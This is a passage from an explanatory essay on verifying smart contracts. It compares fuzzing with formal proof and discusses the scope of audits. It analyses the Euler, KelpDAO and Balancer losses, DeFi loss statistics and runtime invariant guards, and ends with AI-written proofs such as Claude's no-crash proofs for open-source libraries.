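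A reviewer can look for such gaps by trying to describe a program that satisfies every property and still harms its users, or by comparing the specifications of similar functions. A reviewer who compared the specifications of MakerDAO's three auctions would have had reason to ask why only one restricted who could start it.

### Fuzzing compared with proof

Some engineers doubt that proofs are worth the trouble when a fuzzer can test the same properties. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) supports this view with an experiment. The firm took two bugs whose discovery was widely credited to formal verification, wrote the relevant properties in Solidity and ran its fuzzer, Echidna, on an ordinary laptop.

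One was the violation of DAI's equation, which Echidna found in less than a minute. The other was in version 3 of the lending platform Compound. The contract used a list of 16 bits to record which assets a user had deposited, but part of the code read only eight of the bits. It therefore ignored some of the user's collateral, so somebody with plenty of it could have lost it in a forced sale. Within minutes, Echidna found a violation of the property that users' deposits of each asset add up to the recorded total.

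Fuzzing has other advantages. A fuzzer starts from a newly deployed contract and makes real calls, so any counterexample it finds can really occur. MakerDAO's engineers would not have had to wonder whether theirs was possible. A fuzzer also runs the actual library code, so CertiK's wrong placeholder would not have affected it, and a single run of the broken setup function would have shown that the owner's permission was missing.

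But Trail of Bits already knew that both properties were false. In the DAI test, it also had to let the fuzzer act as governance, because only governance can call the two functions. MakerDAO was using fuzzing itself, yet nobody noticed the violation until someone gave the equation to a prover. The experiment shows that a fuzzer can find these bugs once it has the right property and permissions, but not that it would have found them first. Trail of Bits also had a commercial interest, as it had just begun selling a service that writes invariants for clients.

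The main reply from the other side is that fuzzing can't show that a bug is absent. Suppose that each random try has a probability p of triggering a bug. The chance that n independent tries all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, a million tries miss the bug about 37% of the time. If p is one in a trillion, even a billion tries miss it 99.9% of the time. Good fuzzers do better than chance because they steer towards code they have not yet reached, but a clean run doesn't rule out a bug too rare for the test to detect. Barry and Kirstein see the main benefit of proof as covering every path through the code, including rare ones.

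Trail of Bits answers that real projects often don't get this benefit. Engineers may have to rewrite the code for the prover, replace hard functions with summaries or limit how many times a loop runs. The solver may also time out without proving anything. Balancer's simplified mathematics supports this point. The objection is weaker for DAI's equation, where the prover worked on the contract's own code and needed only addition and multiplication.

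Trail of Bits estimates that writing good invariants is 80% of the work whichever tool checks them, and recommends fuzzing many of them before trying to prove any. This is sound advice for most teams, because a fuzzer can refute a bad property in minutes, before anyone spends weeks on a proof. If a property survives fuzzing and users' money depends on it, it is worth proving, because an attacker can choose the one input in a trillion that a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

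## Setting the scope: audits, later changes and settings

Even a proof of a well-tested specification can go out of date when developers add functions or administrators change settings. The lending platform Euler lost about $197 million in March 2023 through a function that its developers had added after earlier audits. KelpDAO's contracts ran as written, but it lost $292 million in April 2026 because one setting made them rely on a single outside verifier.

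### Reading a verification report

Aave, another lending platform, records deposits and debts as tokens. Certora's report on Aave version 3 covers work from 12 November 2021 to 24 January 2022. It lists commit a87d546 as the last version run through the prover. A commit is a saved snapshot of the code, and any later change produces a new commit with a new name. The contracts in scope include AToken, which records deposits, and StableDebtToken and VariableDebtToken, which record loans at stable and variable interest rates. The report links to the prover's results for each.

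| In the report | A reader may infer | A reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| A commit | The results apply to that snapshot | The results apply to the code running today |
| Named contracts | The prover checked these contracts | The prover checked everything that can move users' money |
| Results for each contract | The listed properties hold, under the proof's assumptions | The list includes every property that users need |
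| Start and end dates | Certora worked on the code in that period | Anyone checked later changes or settings |

To check whether the report still applies, a reader has to compare the commit it covers with the contracts now in use. For Aave V3, the two matched for less than a year. In December 2022, Certora (2022) reported on version 3.0.1, a set of fixes to the live contracts, and said that verifying the fixes had revealed two issues. Aave's code repository lists audits and verification by version number and date, which makes the comparison easier.

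The file names in a report are a better guide to its scope than the description around them. The V3 report describes its scope as "Aave's governance system", but the contracts it covers record deposits and loans. Certora used the same phrase that spring in a report on OpenZeppelin's voting contracts, where it makes sense, so it probably comes from a template.

The exclusions can be easy to miss. Certora's *Static aToken V3* (2023) covers one main contract and one library. It says the fixes satisfy the specification "up to the limitations of the Certora Prover", leaving readers to find out what those limitations are. In a report on the lending platform Silo, Certora left out a few rules because it had proved them only with an unreleased version of the prover. In 2020, it verified one of Aave V2's libraries separately from the contracts that call it, so the verification doesn't show whether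 those contracts use the library correctly.

Audit reports should be read the same way. In an August 2025 report on an Aave vault, ChainSecurity stated its assumption that the underlying token makes no ERC-777-style callbacks, and that Aave's risk assessment had checked this, so readers can see whom to ask. ChainSecurity's *Aave V4* lists each file in scope and gives a date and commit for each version of the code. It also lists nine low-severity findings. Aave resolved six by correcting the code and three by changing the specification. Changing the specification may be the right fix, but users should read the change because the contract may now do something they did not expect.

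### The function that Euler added

Lending platforms require borrowers to put up more collateral than they owe. An account is *healthy* if

C · t ≥ D

where C is the value of the collateral, D is the debt and t is the share of the collateral's value that the platform accepts as cover. Suppose t is 85%, and somebody has $100 of collateral and owes $80. The account is healthy, because 85 is more than 80.

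Euler checked this in every function that moves users' funds except donateToReserves, which let users give their collateral to the platform's reserves. If the borrower in the example donated $30, the account would have $70 of collateral against $80 of debt, and the function would not stop this. A donation on its own loses the donor money, but Euler also offered a discount of up to 20% to anyone who took over an unhealthy account. According to Veridise, a security firm, the two features together made the attack profitable, and the other depositors paid for it.

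The published accounts largely agree on who had reviewed the function. eIP-14, a proposal that changed several parts of Euler, introduced it. According to CryptoPotato's summary of a post-mortem by Omniscia, one of Euler's auditors, none of Omniscia's audits covered the function, but another firm's audit did. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that Sherlock, which audits and insures contracts, took responsibility for missing the flaw in its review of eIP-14. The function then stayed on the blockchain for eight months.

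Six firms had audited Euler, as Hacken points out, but not all of them had looked at donateToReserves. The total was therefore a poor measure of the danger. The more relevant number was how many firms had reviewed that function together with the rest of the platform, and the accounts name only Sherlock. Hacken also checked Euler's own tests and found none that covered a donation by a borrower or the health of an account after a donation.

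BlockSec's *Euler Finance Incident* (2024) puts the loss on 13 March 2023 at $197 million. Rekt's breakdown comes to about $196 million, of which $134.6 million was in tokens tied to ether. Euler later recovered stolen funds. Zellic's *Euler* (2023) describes a review, on 10 and 11 April, of a contract that let users claim the recovered money. The reviewers made only two findings, both informational.

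### A property that covers functions not yet written

One property Certora reports proving for Aave V4 is "User actions cannot make healthy accounts unhealthy". That is, if C · t ≥ D holds for an account before a user calls any function, it must hold afterwards.

This property compares the states before and after a single action, so it leaves out the effects of falling prices and accruing interest. Because of those effects, an invariant in the sense of the earlier sections, such as "every account is healthy", would be false on any lending platform. For Euler, a prover could have returned the $30 donation as a counterexample. The balance property that Certora proved for Balancer would not have helped, because a donation only moves collateral from one place in the accounts to another.

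Veridise observes that when a new function leaves out a check that all the others perform, nothing flags the omission. An auditor has to remember that the check should be there, whereas a prover applies the property to every function in the contract, including newly added ones. This works only if the engineer wrote the property for "any" function and listed the exceptions. If the engineer had listed the functions to check, donateToReserves would not have been among them. Someone also has to run the prover again after the change.

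Readers still need the formal wording of the Aave V4 claim to interpret it. Certora has published separate reports on the Hub, which manages the pooled money, the Spoke, which handles borrowing, and the libraries. Trail of Bits (2026) lists a medium-severity finding in Aave V4 titled "Users can become immediately liquidatable after executing an action". Liquidating an account means repaying its debt and taking its collateral. The finding seems to contradict Certora's property, but the two could concern different commits or define health at different moments. Aave Labs, which develops the platform, says it has addressed all the findings from its reviews. Readers would need the commits and the definition of "healthy" to determine whether the two ever conflicted.

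The property also leaves out actions by anyone other than users, so even a complete proof about the code can leave users exposed to a change in a single setting. If Aave's governance lowered t from 85% to 75%, the borrower with $100 of collateral and $80 of debt would become unhealthy without doing anything.

### KelpDAO's single verifier

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether that earns rewards. People can use rsETH on several blockchains through a bridge, which holds tokens on one blockchain while equivalent tokens circulate on another. When someone sends tokens back to Ethereum, the bridge's contract there releases the originals. A contract on Ethereum cannot read other blockchains directly, so it relies on outside services, called verifiers, to confirm that the other side of the transfer happened. The messaging system LayerZero lets each application choose its verifiers and how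 many must agree.

KelpDAO's bridge required one verifier, which the company behind LayerZero ran. On 18 April 2026, that verifier confirmed a transfer that had never taken place, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH. In its May report, LayerZero (2026) explains that attackers had taken control of two of the servers the verifier used to read the other blockchain's state, and had knocked the outside servers offline. Investigators attributed the attack to a North Korean group and found no sign that anyone had stolen the verifier's signing keys. The signatures were genuine, and the contract checked them correctly.

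The property that rsETH holders needed is that the bridge never releases more tokens than people have sent back from other blockchains. The code alone cannot guarantee this. Whether it holds depends on the setting and on how many verifiers an attacker controls:

| Verifiers that must agree | None compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | holds | fails | fails |
| Two | holds | holds | fails |

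The second row assumes that the verifiers are independent. If each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, two independent verifiers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being compromised. But if both read the blockchain through the same servers, that chance may be close to 1%.

KelpDAO and LayerZero disagreed about who was responsible for the single-verifier setting. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), from the day after the theft, attributes the loss to KelpDAO's choice of that setting against LayerZero's advice. yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* reports KelpDAO's reply that the setting was LayerZero's default and that a LayerZero employee had approved it. KelpDAO also cited data showing that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active applications had the same one-verifier minimum. The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1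 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* reports that LayerZero apologized in May for letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. But in its report later that month, LayerZero still said that KelpDAO had once required two verifiers and had reduced the number to one. Unchained quotes an independent researcher who could not prove which setting KelpDAO had started with.

A single check before launch could have caught the problem if the bridge required only one verifier from the start. If KelpDAO reduced the number later, only a check on changes would have caught it.

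### What an audit and a model would have covered

OpenZeppelin uses the KelpDAO case to distinguish code risk from operational risk. It says a contract audit typically does not examine how a team has configured third-party systems, whether the team followed the recommendations for those systems, or what happens if a service outside the blockchain is compromised. It concludes that a code audit would not have caught KelpDAO's weakness and that teams should review settings continuously.

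This is a fair description of the usual audit, but a client can ask for more. Anyone could look up the number of required verifiers, and a reviewer could have compared it with LayerZero's advice in minutes. Certora's recent review for the lending project Spark covered deployed code, configuration and permissions. The distinction may still be right, but OpenZeppelin benefits from it because it sells continuous reviews of this kind.

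Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues for a formal model of the whole system. The modeller would include the verifier as a party, specify what it can do and how it can fail, and work out what follows if somebody compromises it. With only one required verifier, a single false message could release everything the bridge held, which Runtime Verification puts at $1.07 billion at the time. The model would also include the lending platforms that accepted rsETH as collateral, since an attacker could immediately borrow against stolen tokens. The team could then decide whether to require more verifiers, limit how much could move at once, or both.

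Aave shows why the second part belongs in the model. OpenZeppelin reports that the attackers deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH there and borrowed $190 million in ether. Estimates of the debt Aave might not recover ranged from $123 million to $230 million. Aave said nobody had exploited its contracts. An account's health depends on C, the value of the collateral, which in this case depended on KelpDAO's bridge. A proof that no user action makes an account unhealthy does not protect a lender when the collateral loses its backing.

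Runtime Verification, which sells formal models, acknowledges that they do not guarantee safety. A modeller could include the verifier but assume that it is honest, much as the engineers who designed LayerZero's signing service assumed that its servers were. A modeller could also define the failure too narrowly. Runtime Verification writes of $292 million "behind a single key", but the attackers never needed the key, so a model that considered only key theft would have missed the route they took. A model in which a compromised verifier can approve any message covers both that route and a stolen key.

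Whether KelpDAO's loss was a specification failure depends on what one counts as the system. The contract was meant to release tokens when the required verifiers agreed, and it did. But the bridge as a whole lacked the property that no single outside party can release the funds. This resembles the gap at Dexter, except that Dexter had a published specification and a proof. Neither OpenZeppelin nor Runtime Verification mentions a formal specification of KelpDAO's bridge. The closest thing was one layer below, where Certora had verified LayerZero's Endpoint, the contract that delivers messages, in August and September 2023, and that contract worked as intended. The loss is therefore a good guide to what a bridge's specification should contain, but it is weak evidence about how often proofs fail.

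### Rerunning proofs after every change

Aave has gone further than most in treating verification as continuing work. Its engineers added Certora's prover to the automatic checks that run when the V2 code changes, as a copy of the code kept by Instadapp shows. In March 2022, Aave's governance approved Certora's *Continuous Formal Verification* (2022), which replaced separate projects with an ongoing arrangement, initially for six months. For V4, verification began alongside development in March 2025, and Aave Labs says it will continue. The developers also added the fuzzers' invariant tests to the automatic checks.

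Rerunning the old properties catches a change that violates them, such as Euler's donation function, but misses flaws in a new feature that needs a property nobody has written. Each change therefore calls for both rerunning the existing proofs and asking who could gain or lose value through the new code. More people can help with the second task. Certora's *Formal Verification Report AAVE Token V3* describes a programme in which 19 outside participants submitted 275 properties, of which 240 passed Certora's review. The main work ran through July and August 2022, but the last commit Certora ran through the prover is from September 2023, so the properties remained useful after the original project.

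### Putting settings into the specification

An engineer can prove a property for every value of a setting that the code allows, or prove it for the current value and repeat the proof whenever the value changes. With the first approach, the contract for a bridge like KelpDAO's would have to reject a setting that requires only one verifier, because the property "no single compromised verifier can release the funds" fails at that value. As with Uniswap's lock, bounding the setting in the code is usually better.

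LayerZero no longer lets an application use LayerZero's own verifier as its only required one, but the protocol still allows an application to rely on a single verifier run by someone else. LayerZero also advises applications to set their values explicitly, even when they match the defaults. Otherwise, a later change to the defaults could alter a bridge's security without any action by its owner.

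Some settings have no obviously safe value, but a prover can still show what each value implies. *Formal Verification of Aave V3 Liquidation Boundaries*, a March 2026 post on Aave's forum, uses an SMT solver to calculate how far a price must fall in one step before an account can owe more than its collateral covers. The basic relation is simple. For a borrower at the limit, D = C · t. If the price falls by a fraction s, the collateral no longer covers the debt when

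s > 1 − t

A liquidator also receives a bonus b, paid from the collateral, which lowers the threshold to

s > 1 − t · (1 + b)

With t at 80% and b at 6%, the thresholds are 20% and about 15%. These are roughly the post's figures for ether on one of Aave's markets, where the worst recorded fall in a single step was about 12%. Raising t to 85% would reduce the lower threshold to about 10%, below that fall. A vote on t can therefore determine whether the platform would withstand a price fall that has already happened, so the proposal should state the new threshold.

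The specification should also record who can change each setting. ConsenSys Diligence's *Aave Protocol V2* (2020) does this, and warns that a malicious price source could lead to theft. Certora's *Formal Verification of Aave’s protocol-V2* (2020) reported that users could withdraw collateral regardless of their accounts' health if the system changed a certain flag. Certora rated this as low severity because the flag was "system controlled". That rating is reasonable if the people who run the system are careful, but it makes the safety of the collateral depend on them, and users can't judge that safety without knowing who they are.

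Somebody also has to check the changes themselves. Certora's *Monthly Update* (2025) reports that the company reviewed 14 Aave governance proposals in August 2025 and approved them all, though one required further action. If LayerZero's description is right, KelpDAO's arrangement was much looser, since an ordinary account controlled by one private key could change the bridge's verifiers. LayerZero now recommends that such changes require signatures from several people. A delay before each change, like the one MakerDAO uses for governance decisions, would leave time to rerun the proofs with the new value, and for users to withdraw if a proof fails.

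## How often verified and audited contracts fail

Balancer, Dexter and the other cases so far are known because something went wrong, so they show how proofs and audits fail but not how often. The table sorts these cases by how the contracts were checked beforehand. The bottom four rows add large thefts that often come up in the same discussions.

| Case | Checking beforehand | Money taken | Where the gap was |
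|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer V2, 2025 | Proof | More than $100 million | Missing property |
| Uniswap V1, 2020 | Proof of some functions | About $300,000, returned | False assumption |
| Dexter, 2021 | Proof | None | Missing property |
| DAI's equation, 2022 | Proofs of single functions | None | Missing property |
| MakerDAO's auctions, 2019 | Proofs under way | None | Missing permission check |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | Proof of the messaging layer only | $292 million | Unsafe setting |
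| Euler, 2023 | Audits only | $197 million, some recovered | Missing check in a later function |
| bZx, 2020 | Audits only | $8 million, returned | Coding error |
| Curve pools, 2023 | No proof known | More than $11 million | Compiler error |
| Nomad, 2022 | Audit only | $152–190 million | Faulty initial value |
| Wormhole, 2022 | No proof known | About $326 million | Signature check |
| Poly Network, 2021 | No proof known | $611 million | Hash collision |
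| Cetus, 2025 | No proof known | $223 million | Arithmetic overflow |

Balancer V2 is the only case with a published proof, a theft and a property missing from the specification. The Uniswap V1 proof relied on a false assumption, and the verified KelpDAO contract worked as intended. Dexter would have been a second case if a thief had found the flaw before Nomadic Labs did.

The causes in the bottom rows come from two studies. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, traces the theft from Nomad, a bridge, to an initialization bug in a signature check. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, describe the same fault as accepting zero as a valid hash (a short fingerprint of some data). They attribute the loss at Poly Network, another bridge, to a hash collision, in which two different inputs have the same hash. Beyer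 classifies Wormhole as a signature attack and Cetus, on the Sui blockchain, as an overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it.

Some consultancies' web pages describe several of these four as formally verified. They cite no proof, and neither study mentions one, so the label appears to be wrong. Writers also make mistakes about contracts that were verified. Noda (2026), in *From 'Code Is Law' to 'Spec Is Law'*, an article for the infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, says Runtime Verification verified four functions of Uniswap V2, but the description matches the firm's 2018 work on V1.

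It is also hard to establish which projects had been audited. Beyer's list of the twelve largest losses at protocols with a public audit omits Wormhole and Cetus. But it also omits Balancer, which several firms had audited and which lost well over $80 million, the smallest loss on the list. A project's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it had no audit.

### Attacks that automatic tools could have stopped

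Two older studies measured how many real flaws tools could find without anyone writing a specification. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) selected 127 of 181 attacks in which the fault lay in a contract or in the design of a DeFi protocol. They then ran five popular tools, all of which could run without user input, on the contracts that had lost money. The tools included a fuzzer and programs that look for suspicious patterns in code.

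| | Attacks | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks in the study | 127 | $2.33 billion |
| Attacks of a type that at least one tool looks for | 32 | $272 million |
| Attacks that the tools could have prevented | 11 | $149 million |

The tools found 11 of the 13 attacks in the set that involved reentrancy, but nothing else of use. One tool reported functions with the wrong visibility in five of the contracts, but all five reports were false alarms.

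Missing logic or a missing check was the most common cause, with 42 attacks, followed by price source manipulation, with 29. None of the five tools scans for either. A tool can recognize reentrancy in any contract, but it can detect a missing check only if it has a specification of what the contract is supposed to prevent.

Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that semi-automated tools, which take user input such as properties, could have prevented 47 of the attacks. This figure combines two categories, 42 missing checks and 5 logic errors. It assumes that somebody would have written the right property each time, so it is better read as an upper limit for those categories than as a forecast.

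In a study presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023, Zhang and colleagues examined 462 defects reported in audit contests and 54 real exploits, according to Chaliasos and colleagues. *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (2024), a literature review, reports their main finding, that about 80% of exploitable bugs were beyond automatic tools. The tools could handle bugs such as reentrancy and overflow, which break a simple general rule. The flaw in Euler's donation function is an example of a bug they could not handle, because the function looks harmless to anyone who does not know that borrowers' accounts must stay healthy.

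These results come from older tools that work without a specification, so they do not measure how well a prover does with a good one. They suggest that the property being proved matters so much because most of the damage came from flaws that nobody can define without knowing the project.

### Loss figures for 2025 and 2026

More recent data come mostly from companies that sell security services. These data consistently show that faults in contracts cause many of the incidents, but a few operational failures, such as stolen keys, phishing and malware, cause much of the loss.

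Bonuccelli's *Beyond the Audit* reports the security firm Dedaub's figures on 135 large hacks between January 2024 and August 2026. Operational failures account for about a third of the hacks (44) but about two-thirds of the losses ($3.3 billion of $4.9 billion). An AI system classified the causes, six cases are unresolved, and the article promotes Dedaub's new operational reviews. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, groups operational failures with compromised suppliers and the abuse of voting systems. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security and Compliance Report* (2026) covers only one quarter.

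| Source | Period | Incidents | Losses | Operational share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer | January 2022 to March 2026 | 218 | $7.76 billion | 49.6% |
| Bonuccelli | January 2024 to August 2026 | 135 | $4.89 billion | 66.9% |
| Bonuccelli, 2026 only | January to August 2026 | 44 | $1.24 billion | 33.9% |
| Hacken | April to June 2026 | 67 | $0.76 billion | 88.3% |

The bottom two rows cover overlapping periods but give very different shares, probably mainly because the firms classify the KelpDAO and Drift thefts differently. Drift, a platform on the Solana blockchain, lost $285 million after attackers spent six months deceiving its team. Hacken counts both thefts as operational, and together they come to $577 million. Bonuccelli's operational total for 2026 is only about $420 million, so it can't include both. Hacken's operational category also includes a $6.7 million loss that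 it attributes to a missing access check, which sounds like a fault in the code.

Beyer's operational share of 49.6% depends on a similar classification decision. The paper attributes the $624 million Ronin bridge theft to stolen keys, but its operational total for that year is only $502 million, so Ronin must be in another category. Counting it as operational would raise the share to about 58%.

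Incident counts vary between sources even more than causes do. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) reports 344 incidents and over $1.31 billion in losses in the first half of 2026. Hacken counted 44 incidents in the first quarter, according to BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026), and 67 in the second, with combined losses of about $1.25 billion. CertiK's 233 additional incidents therefore add only about $60 million, so most of them must be small. Contract exploits made up 72 of Hacken's 111 incidents but only about 14% of the losses.

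Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* puts total losses in 2025 at about $4 billion, including $512 million from errors in contract logic. CertiK's *Hack3d* puts the total at $3.35 billion. A single theft, from the exchange Bybit, accounts for more than a third of each total. Beyer explains that Bybit's staff approved a disguised change to the contract that held the funds. Auditors had reviewed the contract but not the interface the staff used to approve changes.

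One month's losses can overturn all these shares. The security firm PeckShield counted $6.48 billion of losses in October 2026, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026), more than Dedaub's sample contains for 32 months. *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) names the exchange Binance as the most notable victim of the recent thefts. How analysts classify October's losses will largely determine the published shares for 2026. Losses were much lower in November. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports CertiK's total of $268.2 million, of which $207.6 million came from wallet breaches.

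A proof about a contract can't prevent the theft of a key that the contract is designed to accept. On these figures, even a complete specification for every contract would not have prevented a large part of the losses, though it could have prevented many of the incidents.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Of Beyer's 218 incidents, 105 hit protocols that had already had at least one public audit. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that six audited protocols were exploited in the first quarter of 2026, one of them after 18 audits. Hacken concludes from its second-quarter figures that a prior audit did not predict which protocols would be exploited.

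These numbers describe the victims, whereas a failure rate also requires the number of audited protocols that nobody robbed. Let *a* be the share of all protocols that have had an audit. With 105 audited victims and 113 others,

risk for audited protocols / risk for the others = (105 / a) / (113 / (1 − a))

The 105 cases are consistent with audits being harmful, useless or very effective, because nobody knows what share of protocols have been audited. If the share is 30%, audited protocols are about twice as likely to lose money as unaudited ones. If it is 50%, the risks are nearly equal. If it is 80%, audited protocols face less than a quarter of the risk that unaudited ones do.

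The gap is worse for formal verification. No public register lists every contract with a proof, the version the proof covers and whether anyone still uses it. Suppose there were 100 verified projects and Balancer were the only one to lose money through a missing property. The observed rate would be 1%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5%. Even a complete register would leave a wide range of plausible rates because there are so few failures.

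Comparing verified projects with unverified ones would also mislead, because they differ in other ways. A project that can pay for a proof usually holds more money, which attracts more capable thieves, and its code is often more complicated. Both differences make verification look less effective than it is. Such a project probably also has audits, a bug bounty and experienced engineers, which make verification look more effective than it is. The available data don't allow anyone to separate these effects.

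The failure rate also depends on what counts as an audit failure. Beyer says nine of the twelve largest losses at audited protocols had causes outside the usual scope of an audit, but the causes in the paper's own list support only eight. The other four are Nomad, Euler, Qubit Finance and Fei/Rari. The paper's text omits Fei/Rari from these exceptions, although it lost $80 million through reentrancy, a fault auditors routinely look for. Still, Beyer is right that an audit of one part of a system should not count as a failure when thieves enter through another.

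None of these data include prevented losses. If a prover finds a bug before release, nobody learns whether a thief would have found it. Companies that sell proofs can publish the number of serious bugs they have caught, but they have an interest in presenting each one as a prevented loss. A study by Perez and Livshits, which Beyer cites, suggests caution about such claims. Attackers exploited fewer than 2% of the 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Many of those reports may have been false alarms, and many of the contracts held little money.

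A fairer comparison would match projects by age, type and the amount of money they hold, and follow them over time. It would also record which version of the code each proof covers and which properties the proof establishes. Verification firms have most of this information and could publish it, including for projects that later lost money.

### Checking invariants while the contract runs

Developers can also use an invariant to protect a contract without a proof, by writing it into the code as a condition, often called a guard, that the contract checks during each transaction. If the condition is false, the contract reverts the transaction. Uniswap V2's check on the product of its reserves works this way.

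A guard has a large advantage over a proof because it only has to check the current values. A proof must cover every possible state, and the arithmetic of a stable pool may make that too hard. Even if nobody could prove the share-value property, Balancer's pools could have enforced it by rejecting any operation that lowered the value of a pool token.

The venture capital firm a16z has proposed making this standard practice under the slogan "spec is law". As Noda describes it, developers would first try to prove properties of the whole system and then enforce the same properties during every transaction. Even an unfamiliar attack would have to satisfy them, so a16z expects only tiny or extremely difficult attacks to remain.

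#### Guards learned from past transactions

Chen and colleagues tested a version that takes less work, in which software derives the guards. Their tool, Trace2Inv, has 23 templates, such as "no withdrawal may exceed a certain amount", and fills in the numbers from a contract's past transactions. The researchers applied it to 42 contracts that had lost money in 27 attacks. For each contract, the tool derived guards from the first 70% of the transactions, and the researchers tested those guards on the rest and on the attack.

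Harvest Finance lost about $33.8 million in October 2020 to an attacker who used a contract to call its withdrawal function. Only ordinary user accounts had called that function before, so a guard restricting withdrawals to ordinary accounts would have stopped the theft without affecting any earlier user.

Two combinations of guards did best:

| What a transaction must satisfy | Attacks stopped, out of 27 | Harmless transactions blocked, on average |
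|---|---|---|
| It comes from an ordinary account, uses a normal amount of computation and stays under a cap on key values | 23 | 3.99% |
| It comes from an ordinary account and satisfies either a time lock or the cap | 20 | 0.28% |

The paper's abstract gives 23 attacks and 0.28% in the same sentence, but the two figures come from different combinations. The researchers also considered attackers who know about the guards and adapt, and judged that such attackers could still have profited in three of the 23 cases, or in two of the 20.

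The guards added at most 0.68% to transaction fees in the four contracts measured, assuming a cheaper form of temporary storage that compilers did not yet fully support. With ordinary storage, they added up to 4.09%. The loss of flexibility may matter more. If only ordinary accounts can use a contract, other contracts can't build on it, and much of DeFi consists of contracts that use one another. In a sample of ten harmless transactions that the second combination blocked, none had a simple way around the guard.

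Templates also leave out much of what developers want to enforce. Chen and colleagues collected 2,181 checks from 63 audited projects and found that 1,098 were specific to one protocol, so no general template would cover them.

#### Guards written by people

*Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested guards written for individual contracts. Two researchers independently spent up to eight hours on each attack, using published analyses of it to write a condition that would have stopped it. The team then replayed each attack against the contract with its guard added, and all 28 guards in the final set blocked the attack.

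This result shows less than it seems to, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the set includes only guards that worked. They managed to write one for 28 of 53 attacks, even though, unlike developers writing guards before release, they knew exactly which attack to stop.

The team also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, and 98.3% had the same outcome with the guard in place. However, two busy contracts supplied about 93% of those transactions, and without them the share falls to about 80%. Some of the changed outcomes were desirable because the guards stopped earlier thefts or misuse, but about 970 of the 1,526 came from guards that were too strict. At Yearn, a service that invests users' deposits, the guard would have rejected 88 of 93 earlier calls to one function, all from a program doing routine work.

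Bobadilla and colleagues then ran three automatic invariant generators on the contracts. The tools produced many candidates but recovered only 2 of the 28 invariants that had stopped the attacks.

#### Omissions carry over from the specification

Balancer had a formal specification, but its rounding error violated none of the properties Certora had proved. This contradicts Noda's claim that a formal specification would have caught the error "by definition". Enforcing the same properties during every trade would not have caught it either, because a runtime check stops only what violates the condition someone chose for it.

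A guard in Dexter would have rejected the unsafe sale only if it used the exchange's actual token balance rather than its recorded one. KelpDAO's bridge could not check the property that mattered, because that property depended on events on another blockchain. A daily limit on releases would have reduced the loss without preventing it.

Guards can also prevent honest users from withdrawing if a condition is wrong or if prices move outside the range that the developers expected. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend updating limits that depend on changing values such as prices. Somebody then needs the power to change those limits, and a thief who gains that power can switch off the protection.

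Euler had a runtime check on the health of accounts, but its developers left it out of one function. Proving that every function that moves users' funds ends with this check would have exposed the omission before release, and it is much easier than proving that accounts always stay healthy.

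## Proofs and specifications written by AI

Guards and proofs enforce only the properties that somebody has chosen. Experts' time used to limit that choice, because a single proof could take weeks. In 2026 AI systems began writing millions of lines of proofs. That June, Lean (2026), the organization behind the proof assistant, quoted Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

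Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that language models would suit proof writing because nobody needs to trust them. A model may write nonsense, but the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. No comparable program rejects a specification for leaving out what users need.

The time saved by automating proofs depends on how much of the work is proof. For Dexter, the specification took two person-weeks and the proof four. Fully automating the proof would have cut the total by two-thirds but left the flaw in place. If writing invariants is 80% of the work, as Trail of Bits estimates, automating the proofs would save only a fifth.

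### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The properties came from existing tests. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software. For each library, programmers had already written entry points, short programs that pass generated input to the library's functions. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted the entry points into formal specifications, each requiring that no input causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic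 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must exit normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data.

According to OpenNET, the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One bug, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

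The guarantees cover only inputs under 64 MB, in a model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most computers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different code. The proofs also do not cover library functions that no entry point calls.

For smart contracts, the choice of property is a more serious limit. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still satisfies the no-crash property. The closest equivalent to a crash on Ethereum is a reverted transaction, which undoes any transfers. The thefts from Balancer and Euler succeeded because every operation finished normally, so a no-crash proof would not have prevented them. Claude did prove a stronger property for one program, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

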